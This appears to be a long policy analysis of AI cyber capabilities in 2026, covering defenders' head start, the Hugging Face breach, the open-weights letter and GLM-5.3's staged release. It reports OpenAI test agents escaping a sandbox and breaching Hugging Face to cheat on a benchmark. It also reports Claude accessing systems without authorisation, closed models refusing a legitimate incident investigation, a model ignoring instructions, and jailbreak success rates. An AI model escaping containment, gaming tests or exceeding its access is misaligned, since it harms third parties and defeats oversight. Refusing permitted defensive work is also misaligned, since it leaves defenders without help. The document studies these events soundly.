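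Other evidence points to both longer and shorter gaps. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of public and private tests, suggests that the general gap is almost twice as long as public tests show, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them. Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that GLM-5.3 outscored Fable 5 on one test of finding known flaws. Six to eight months from April seems a fair estimate of the lead, which would end sooner for simple tasks than for long attacks.

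AISI attributes April's jump to two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was on public sale by June. For part of the period, the defenders' lead therefore depended as much on OpenAI's safeguards as on Anthropic's restrictions. The lead was also shorter for the organisations that joined Glasswing in June.

### What defenders can do with six to eight months

Finding flaws now takes less time than confirming and reporting them, writing repairs and getting users to install them. By 22 May Anthropic had told open-source developers about an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and they had repaired 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Many of the developers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down.

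Anthropic expects its search of open-source software to find nearly 3,900 serious flaws. If developers had repaired 75 in the roughly six weeks since the April launch, repairing the rest at that pace would take more than six years. The pace should rise, because people who report flaws usually give developers 90 days to repair them, and most of the reports were recent. Once begun, a repair takes two weeks on average. But even a fivefold increase in pace would leave most of the flaws unrepaired when the head start ends.

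Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Anthropic reports that customers of its Claude Security tool, which runs on a publicly available model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A large firm with its own engineers can probably fix its most dangerous flaws within the head start, but a small open-source project that the firm depends on may not. Money and staff for such projects might therefore protect more people than wider access to the model. Anthropic is giving open-source groups $4 million, far less than the $100 million it is providing in free use of the model, which will produce still more reports for those groups to handle.

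Defenders can also prepare for flaws that nobody has patched yet. Anthropic repeats the standard advice to require two-factor authentication, configure networks more strictly and keep full records of activity. These measures limit what intruders can do, whichever flaw they use. Organisations also need to install patches faster, since criminals already race to attack systems that lack the latest one.

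Some of the most widely used software is hard to update. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, that would let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but a device stays exposed until its manufacturer or owner installs the new version.

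## July 2026: the Hugging Face breach, the industry letter and Anthropic's refusal to sign

Anthropic and OpenAI both use filters that block requests resembling preparations for a cyberattack. In July 2026 such filters blocked requests from Hugging Face staff who were investigating an attack by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face hosts most of the world's open models, and Washington was already debating whether to restrict Chinese open models, so the breach soon became evidence in that debate.

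### The breach

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test has 898 tasks, each of which requires an AI agent to turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI ran it without the filters that protect its public products, to see the most the models could do. The agents worked in a sandbox, a set of computers whose only internet connection was through a program that fetched software packages.

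From 8 July the agents got out through a flaw in that program unknown to its maker. OpenAI reconstructed their next steps in its August report. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. They found 14 Hugging Face access credentials in a public dataset, then uploaded datasets of their own that made the company's servers reveal passwords and run the agents' commands. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

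Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) reprints the company's summary, in which it concludes that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, found that about 700 agents took part.

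OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents in an ExploitGym run that were scanning the company's internal network. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. Hugging Face detected the break-in through its own monitoring and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

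### The closed models refuse to help

Hugging Face wanted AI to read a log of more than 17,000 events, full of attack commands and malicious code, to find out what the agents had done. Its staff first sent the material to closed models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' filters blocked these requests because they cannot tell an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused much of the work.

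Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model, on its own computers. Its staff used the model to decipher most of the agents' encrypted code and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Nothing in the log, including the stolen passwords, left the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that relying on closed models during an attack is dangerous. He said open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His company's business depends on open models. In its more cautious written account, the company called the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other organisations to choose a capable model and get it running on their own computers before an attack.

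### Would vetted access have been enough?

The episode shows that a filter can block a legitimate defender in an emergency, but not that defenders need published weights. Hugging Face needed, at short notice, a capable model that would read malicious code, and a closed developer can provide one to customers it has checked.

Under a programme described in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, security professionals could already apply to have some of the blocks lifted, and the company aimed to decide within two business days. Axios reported in June that OpenAI was also vetting security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. If Hugging Face had enrolled with Anthropic that month, Opus might well have read the log.

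Enrolling during the attack would have been much less useful. The agents did most of their damage over a weekend, and an application on Monday 13 July might have been answered on Wednesday, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Anthropic's programme did not cover Fable, and the company warned that approved users might still have requests blocked. Members had to let Anthropic keep records of what they sent, so the stolen passwords would have left Hugging Face's control.

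Following Hugging Face's advice takes just as much planning. A hospital without suitable computers cannot start running GLM-5.2 in the middle of an attack. Vetted access is probably easier for most organisations to arrange in advance, though a company that already runs large models may prefer to keep its logs on its own computers.

Both developers have since made vetted access easier to get. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. Anthropic reorganised its own programme in October, and its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now offers a "Defense Access" tier that explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, includes the Mythos models and accepts individuals who prove their identity. The target turnaround is still two days, and most members still have to let Anthropic keep records. The refusals in July therefore resulted partly from a fault in how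 closed developers had designed their services, which they can correct.

However, vetted access cannot make defenders independent. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a protest letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, after the US government's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. The order cut off approved customers too, but it did not take away models that people had downloaded.

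The breach also gives only limited support to the idea that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. Most of the attack came from an unreleased OpenAI prototype that was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's newest public model. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, yet it was good enough to analyse the log. Finding the flaws in Hugging Face's servers before the agents did might have required a much stronger model, and the incident does not show that an open model could have done it.

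### Kimi K3 and the talk of restrictions

On 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *China’s Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot, which Alibaba backs, planned to publish the weights on 27 July. K3 matched or beat the best American models in some tests, although government testers found it well behind them in cyber skills. Moonshot also charged far less for it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says K3's combination of open weights, low prices and few guardrails delighted technologists and alarmed national security officials.

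Moonshot had a practical reason to publish its model. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Since it could not serve all its customers, it had less to lose by letting others run the model.

US officials had been considering restrictions on Chinese models for about a year. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists several options, including putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American business unless the government grants a licence. Another was to let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials who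 feared stifling innovation had blocked these efforts, but some of them had since left, and Kimi K3 gave the push for restrictions new momentum.

US officials also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling American models. China's Ministry of Commerce responded that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) notes that Beijing was apparently considering its own export limits, which could cover open models. Foreign users could therefore lose access to future versions of Chinese models whatever Washington decided.

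David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, opposed restrictions and used the Hugging Face case to argue that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. This argument applies marginal-risk reasoning to filters, and it would let the most permissive developer set the standard for all the others.

Schneier said there would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face. Officials were discussing the danger of Chinese open models, but the most serious AI break-in on record had come from a closed American developer.

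### The letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open weights. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike among the signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 70 signatories, and a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

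Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let small businesses and universities build on advanced AI cheaply, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace.

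OpenAI signed the letter despite its concerns about powerful open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes both companies warning policymakers about them, and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism". These positions can be compatible, since OpenAI publishes gpt-oss and can oppose "premature" restrictions while supporting ones it considers timely. Its spokesperson said that China's progress was not an argument against openness and called for a national system for evaluating new models.

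Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his reply on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Publishing weights makes no difference to that risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. He also feared misuse by criminals and terrorists, but a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop them.

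He proposed tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He accepted much of the letter's economic argument but disputed its claims about safety.

| Question | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments ban open weights? | No | No |
| Does wide access help defenders? | Yes, because attackers already use advanced AI | It may help attackers more, above all in biology |
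| Are closed models safer? | Not inherently, and relying on a few creates single points of failure | Potentially, because a developer can monitor and withdraw them |
| Does openness help people build safeguards? | Yes, because many researchers can examine the model | The opposite is at least as likely |
| What should justify limits? | "Real and demonstrated harms" | Tests before release, for open and closed models alike |

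The last row contains the main practical disagreement. Waiting until harm appears is sensible for most products because the maker can then recall them, but nobody can recall published weights. A rule that applies only after people are harmed would therefore come too late to restrict the model that harmed them. The two positions are close if a dangerous result in a laboratory test counts as a demonstrated harm, but the signatories do not say whether it does.

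The government appears to have backed away from a ban. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration focused on making American models more competitive after the outcry in Silicon Valley. Axios reported on 5 August that limits on the use of Chinese models were still under negotiation.

### Do comparable models favour the defender?

The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar strength to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Delangue adds that publishing weights is the fastest way to equip everyone, including organisations too small to get a large developer's attention.

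This works for software if defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers use them. In an invented example, a new open model can find all 30 serious flaws in a company's software in a day. The company can repair five at a time, and each repair takes two weeks, Anthropic's average for open-source projects, so fixing them all takes 12 weeks. An attacker who downloads the model on the same day needs only one flaw and can use it that evening. The model helps the attacker more during those 12 weeks, but afterwards the company is safer than before because the flaws are gone.

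Publication is therefore most dangerous in the first weeks. This supports giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but not keeping models closed forever. New code brings new flaws, though, so the safer period may not last.

Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccine development. Its first doses reached the public within a year, but by then about 300,000 Americans had died.

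Unlike a software patch, a vaccine needs trials, factories and a separate injection for each person. AI might shorten the design stage, but not most of these later steps. The claim that comparable tools favour the defender is therefore much weaker for pandemics than for software.

Amodei's argument also assumes that a model could make up for an attacker's lack of laboratory skill, which nobody has confirmed. When OpenAI altered gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, the model still scored below experts at solving practical laboratory problems. Some defences, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, work whichever model an attacker uses. Amodei claims only that an attacker's advantage is at least as likely as the alternative, and he wants tests to settle the question.

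The signatories could accept all of this and publish models that are strong in cyber defence and weak in biology, but this is difficult because one set of weights contains both abilities. A closed developer can sell help with software while filtering questions about biological viruses, whereas a developer that publishes weights releases all of the model's abilities. Its best option is to remove hazardous biology from the training data, which has had mixed results.

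### Are closed models single points of failure?

The signatories say that relying on a few closed models is dangerous because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. Amodei did not answer this point directly, and the summer's events support part of it. In June, government action disabled two leading models for everyone. In July, several hosted services refused the same kind of request, so having more than one supplier did not help Hugging Face.

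OpenAI also failed to notice that its own agents had broken into another company, and disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had investigated and reported the attack. Anthropic reviewed its own tests only in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and found that Claude had reached the real systems of three organisations without authorisation.

Publishing weights would not have prevented the breach. Restricting access to a model and isolating it during tests are separate safeguards, and the isolation failed. A developer that plans to publish its weights also has to test them first, often with the refusals removed, and its agents could escape in the same way. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype. It could not have taken the model out of use if others had copies.

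Open release also has a single point of failure, because most people get open models from Hugging Face, which the agents broke into. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models. If they had altered a popular one, thousands of users could have downloaded the corrupted files, although people who already had a clean copy would have been unaffected.

This argument is strongest as a case for redundancy. A hospital that can switch between two hosted models and one on its own computers will cope better with a shutdown, a hack or an overcautious filter than one that depends on a single model. Open models therefore have safety value as a reserve. Developers don't have to publish their newest and strongest models to provide this, and Hugging Face managed with a model that was some months behind. Zuckerberg's central worry, about a few companies holding too much power,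 is a separate argument.

### Does openness help to build safeguards?

The signatories argue that a broad community can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop protections. Researchers depend on open models. According to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, an August study found that they featured in 44 percent of this year's research papers that used a single family of models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Amodei himself cites work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that may make open models safer.

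A method that researchers develop on an open model can protect other models, including closed ones, but it may do little for copies of the open model that people have already downloaded. In September the security company Mindgard tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi 2.6. CBS News reports that within a week its researchers had got past the model's restrictions through conversation, and that the model then provided recipes for explosives and nerve agents. Mindgard reported this to Moonshot and received no reply. As the signatories would predict, outsiders had found a serious fault, but nobody is known to have repaired it.

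Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, and such attacks also work on closed models. But anyone with an open model's weights can permanently remove its refusals, which is why Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open models "effectively meaningless".

He overstates the point a little, since refusals still protect honest users who never try to remove them. But he is right about determined misuse of the open models now available. The signatories therefore have a stronger case about research than about the safety of any particular open model.

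### Testing every capable model

Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber risks, biological risks and the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend (alignment risk). The tests would apply to the most capable models, open or closed, from any country, but not to the weaker models that startups and universities usually build. He argues that tests should be used to determine whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it. At the time, the US government was working on its own testing plan, which reportedly covered only closed models.

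Suppose a test finds that a model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus once its refusals are removed. A closed developer could still pass because of its filters and bans, but one planning to publish the weights probably could not. The same rule would often produce different results for models with identical abilities, as would a strict reading of Meta's framework.

That difference is fair if the closed developer's protections work. Fable 5 had passed its developer's checks, but Amazon's researchers got round its safeguards within days of launch. Testers would therefore have to attack closed models' filters as persistently as they alter open models' weights. Otherwise a closed developer could pass by promising protections that a clever user can defeat.

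A testing requirement would be hard to enforce. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that only models that pass testing be allowed on the American market. This would give foreign developers a reason to cooperate, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading a model that failed. Amodei made the same objection to a ban on Chinese models, and he accepts that testing would have to be global. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it too. Until China cooperates, American rules could delay an American open model without delaying a Chinese one of equal strength.

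### Who gains from which argument

Each company's position in July suited its business. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who led the letter, has said that "free AI should be great for chips". Nvidia would also lose sales if Washington adopted Amodei's proposal to keep powerful chips out of China. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it little. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that can run anyone's model.

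Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they control, and cheap open models could force them to lower their prices. Both were preparing to go public, and investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Sacks called the leading closed companies a duopoly that wanted the government to eliminate its open-source competition, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Anthropic's absence from the letter fuelled the accusation.

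Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026) that the heads of closed companies would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they saw a serious competitive threat. But someone who believed that open models could help cause a pandemic would also lobby against them, so the lobbying cannot show which motive these executives have.

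Proving that one side is acting out of self-interest would not settle the dispute. Nearly every argument on both sides serves the interests of whoever makes it, and such arguments can still be true. Vaccines take a long time to make and distribute even if Anthropic profits from saying so, and filters locked out Hugging Face's investigators even if Nvidia sells more chips as a result.

A company's interests matter when it relies on evidence that only it can see. Anthropic's figures on misuse and Nvidia's claim that open development produces stronger defence both need outside checks. Interests also help explain what each side leaves out. The letter discusses cyberattacks but never mentions biological weapons, where its argument is weakest. Amodei discusses attackers and defenders at length but does not discuss the breach, in which Anthropic's models refused to help a defender.

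Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more trust. Hugging Face had an interest in treating the breach as proof that filters on closed models do harm, but it did not do so. Amodei's rejection of a ban that would have protected Anthropic from competitors also deserves some extra trust, but less, because his other proposals would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

Amodei's proposed tests would apply to Anthropic's own models and exempt most small developers, which counts against the charge of regulatory capture. Some suspicion remains about what would count as passing. If closed models could pass because of filters that nobody independent had tried to break, the rule would protect Anthropic's market without making anyone safer.

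## GLM-5.3: an open release in stages and its outside tests

On 14 August 2026, three weeks after Nvidia and its allies published the open-weights letter, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai is the Beijing company whose GLM-5.2 had helped Hugging Face investigate the July breach. It said the new model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for about two weeks while it ran more tests and strengthened the safeguards.

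This was a change for the company, whose documents for GLM-4.5 had mentioned none of the safeguards in Casper and colleagues' 2025 survey. It may also have been a first for China. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that later co-wrote a safety framework with Z.ai, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

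### A skill that grew faster than expected

In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that cyber skill "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. It calls the skill "emergent", a word researchers use for abilities that nobody aimed for. But Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai may have aimed for an improvement and got a bigger one than it planned. In that case a hurried decision to delay makes sense, though a company that trains a model to hack can also plan the safety tests before the training ends.

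Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. CyberGym tests whether a model can find a flaw in code and confirm that it is real. Z.ai called its result state of the art, but a gap of 0.7 points could be due to chance on 1,507 tasks attempted once each. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a technical review of the launch, concluded that the model was a real improvement on GLM-5.2 but rejected the claim to first place.

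GLM-5.3 was further behind at turning flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack, it scored 54.4 percent against 78.0 for Mythos 5. It completed 130 tasks in six hours on ExploitGym, the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

Marginal risk depends more on the comparison with other open models. Kimi K3, the strongest open rival in government cyber tests that summer, scored 80.0 percent on CyberGym and 32.2 percent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's table. CAISI had measured 32 percent for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which suggests that Z.ai ran the test fairly. Publishing GLM-5.3 would therefore add little to people's existing ability to find flaws, but a good deal to their ability to exploit them.

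GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from post-training. Z.ai raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4 percent about two months after it released GLM-5.2. Because the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, a skilled team with enough computing power could have attempted something similar. A developer that ran a worst-case fine-tuning test on GLM-5.2 in June with modest resources would probably have missed how much further training could add.

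### What each stage could teach Z.ai

Z.ai first gave the model to selected launch partners and promised to widen the group later. It reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme, which resembled Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Expert partners can find out what a model can do and where its refusals fail, and they can search important software for flaws and report them before attackers have the same tool. But their tests cannot show how thousands of strangers will use the model, and because Z.ai chose the partners, outsiders cannot know how hard they tried to break it.

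SiliconANGLE reported on 17 August that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use GLM-5.3. Z.ai had said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Because subscribers used the model on Z.ai's own computers, the company could see which harmless requests the screening blocked and which harmful ones got through, and then adjust the screening for everyone.

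Z.ai had already announced that it would release the weights in about two weeks. Anyone planning a serious attack with GLM-5.3 had good reason to wait and run a private copy that nobody could monitor. The hosted stage could therefore reveal ordinary faults and clumsy or impatient misuse, but probably not the serious attacks that Z.ai had most reason to fear.

The hosted stage also left out some defenders. noze points out that until the weights were released, organisations that cannot let their code leave their own network could not use GLM-5.3. Hugging Face had the same problem in July with its stolen passwords.

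### What ended when the weights went out

Z.ai published the weights at the end of August. Its screening and monitoring run on its own service and do not cover copies that people run themselves. The trusted access programme also lost most of its purpose, because the weights include the skills it reserved for verified users. The only safeguard released with the model was its trained refusals, which users can remove.

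By 6 September, GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads, 37 compressed versions that need less memory, and three versions that other people had trained further. The download count includes automated downloads and repeat visits, so the number of users was much smaller. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that several developers published copies with weakened refusals within days of the launch.

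GLM-5.3's size gives some protection against misuse. The model has 753 billion parameters and needs about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* stresses how much computing power a usable copy takes. That rules out a teenager with a gaming computer, but not a criminal group that can rent machines by the hour. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, under a permissive licence.

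Two users thought Z.ai's extra fortnight had changed the model itself. One complained on Hugging Face of *More refusals than 5.2* and said the refusals sounded exactly like Claude's. Another, GrizzlyBear5678, said in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion* that the model sometimes made it impossible to get anything done. Two complaints are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Anthropic's finding that the unaltered model refuses direct malicious requests.

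### What outside testers found

The first major outside result came from CAISI on 17 September. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind the best American models on a combination of cyber tests. Some of those American models were available only to vetted users, unlike GLM-5.3, which anyone can download.

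Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic had expected rivals to Mythos Preview since April, and the paper stated that "those models have now arrived". The researchers used ExploitBench, which draws its tasks from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and counted only complete, working attacks. They also used an internal test in which a model must take full control of a running program.

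In late October the security firm Irregular reported tests of GLM-5.3 on longer attacks that require several dependent steps. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

| Tester | What the test measured | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
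|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Progress towards a working browser attack | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Anthropic | Complete browser attacks | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of a program | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Irregular | Attacks with many steps | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |

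GLM-5.3 looks much closer to the leading models in Anthropic's rows than in Z.ai's own figures. One reason is that Z.ai compared it with Mythos 5, from June, while Anthropic used Mythos Preview, from April. Their scoring also differs, with Z.ai giving credit for partial progress and Anthropic counting only complete successes.

The difference between 50 and 56 successes is too small to show that either model is better. The 410 attempts were probably ten at each of the test's 41 tasks, so a few tasks could account for most of the successes. The gap between 4 and 6 percent on the internal test is even weaker evidence of a difference. The zero scores on that test are more informative: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored zero, as did Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model in February.

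These results show that Anthropic's Glasswing partners lost their head start on complete attacks against one browser component when Z.ai published the weights, less than five months after the April announcement. Irregular's results suggest that the head start lasts longer for attacks with many steps, although the closed models' scores of 9 out of 10 and 12 out of 12 come from different sets of scenarios.

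Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model to see how much it helped them. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. This took a day of the model's time and less than an hour of a researcher's. In a second session, the smaller Flash model built an attack from two publicly known flaws with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees. The researchers were specialists who knew what to ask for, so a beginner might not do as well. But the tests show that experts can build such attacks in far less of their own time, which had been one limit on how many anyone could prepare.

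Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that Irregular found a reason to discount some scores. In tests of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that the researchers examined, so it may have recognised some of the flaws from its training data rather than discovered them. On CyberGym, Z.ai removed the code's edit history and blocked most websites to stop the model from looking up answers, but neither precaution prevents recall. The previously unknown browser flaws in Anthropic's session are better evidence of discovery.

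In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after the researchers told it not to. This should concern honest users more than the hacking results, because a company that gives an agent access to its systems relies on the agent to follow restrictions.

### How easily the refusals fail

Anthropic's researchers tried three simple techniques for bypassing GLM-5.3's safeguards. The model engaged with harmful cyber requests in 64 percent of tests with the first, 92 percent with the second and 100 percent with the third, which requires altering the weights. Altering them cut the model's refusal rate from above 90 percent to about 2 or 3 percent on two of three collections of harmful requests, while its general scientific ability stayed about the same.

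None of the techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The one that alters the weights failed because Anthropic keeps its weights private, so that result is evidence about restricted access and not about the quality of Claude's refusals. The other two were still unequal tests, because Claude has separate filters that an attacker must also get past, while a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has only the safeguards Z.ai trained into it. This difference matters to anyone deciding whether to publish weights, but it doesn't show that Z.ai trained its model carelessly.

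The 64 percent is the more awkward result for Z.ai, because that technique only requires rewording the request. Two weeks of extra safety work had not fixed this weakness, even though a vetted partner could have found it in an afternoon. Irregular reported no refusals for its offensive tasks. The two findings are compatible if Irregular presented its tasks as tests, but the reports do not establish whether it did.

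CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July and found that it may be harder to trick than other Chinese open models. But it would help with building attacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so it probably knows about as much biology. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights only because of cyber risk.

### Anthropic as a witness

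Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers come to see cheap Chinese models as dangerous. It had also just called for slower AI development, and Tom's Hardware noted that the company had released two new Claude models within days of that call. The publication also found Anthropic's demonstration unsurprising, because copies of open models with altered refusals are common.

The capability findings are well supported despite this. Anthropic said they broadly matched CAISI's, Irregular reached a similar ranking with different tests, and Z.ai had announced that the model was dangerous enough to delay. CAISI is not neutral between American and Chinese companies either, but Z.ai's only reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product would be to impress customers.

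Anthropic is the only source for the claim that the techniques never worked on Claude. Amazon's researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards in June, though Anthropic has since improved them. Still, a company that tests its own product and a rival's on the same day has little incentive to test its own as hard.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber abilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledge that the same abilities can help defenders. They reported the browser flaws to the software's maintainers. They want governments to run independent safety tests on GLM-5.3's successors.

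### Z.ai's case for publishing

Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. At the launch, it had argued that a few closed companies should not control advanced defensive tools when small security teams and open-source developers need them too. Alongside the model, it announced an "Open Source Shield" programme, which audits selected open-source projects and gives defenders access. Wagner called this a Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics that sees openness as an asset".

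Some of this work had begun before the weights were released. On 18 August, noze counted 2,436 reports in Z.ai's public register of software flaws. Of the flaws, 1,097 were critical or high in severity, spread across 269 open-source projects. Clouditera Security had submitted 56 percent of the reports, and two university laboratories and another security firm had submitted most of the rest. noze therefore cautions against treating the register as a measure of what GLM-5.3 can do.

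The register also shows that the delay gave software developers little time to make repairs, since an average repair takes as long as the whole delay. By 18 August, Z.ai had disclosed the details of 53 flaws and was withholding those of the other 2,383, as is normal while developers prepare repairs. Some of the withheld flaws may already have been repaired, but about ten days later anyone could download a model good at finding and exploiting such flaws.

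Earlier in the summer, Joshua Saxe had argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a dangerous model was already openly available. Online crime involves many kinds of work, from breaking in to moving money, and he thought a private AI agent that helps with all of it could change the business more than one that excels at a single task. Criminals could run GLM-5.2 privately but could not get Mythos. If he is right, Z.ai began staging its releases one model too late, and delaying GLM-5.3 could have only a limited effect.

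Test results cannot show what criminals have done with the model, and this is hard to learn for any open model. Anthropic could describe misuse of Claude in September because it holds the account records. Z.ai has such records only for its hosted service. After an attack, investigators may be able to tell that an AI agent was involved but not which model it used, particularly if someone has altered the model.

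### A different outcome, or only a later date?

A staged release can change the outcome in three ways. The developer may learn something that makes it withhold the weights, it may improve the model before publishing them, or others may use the time to prepare.

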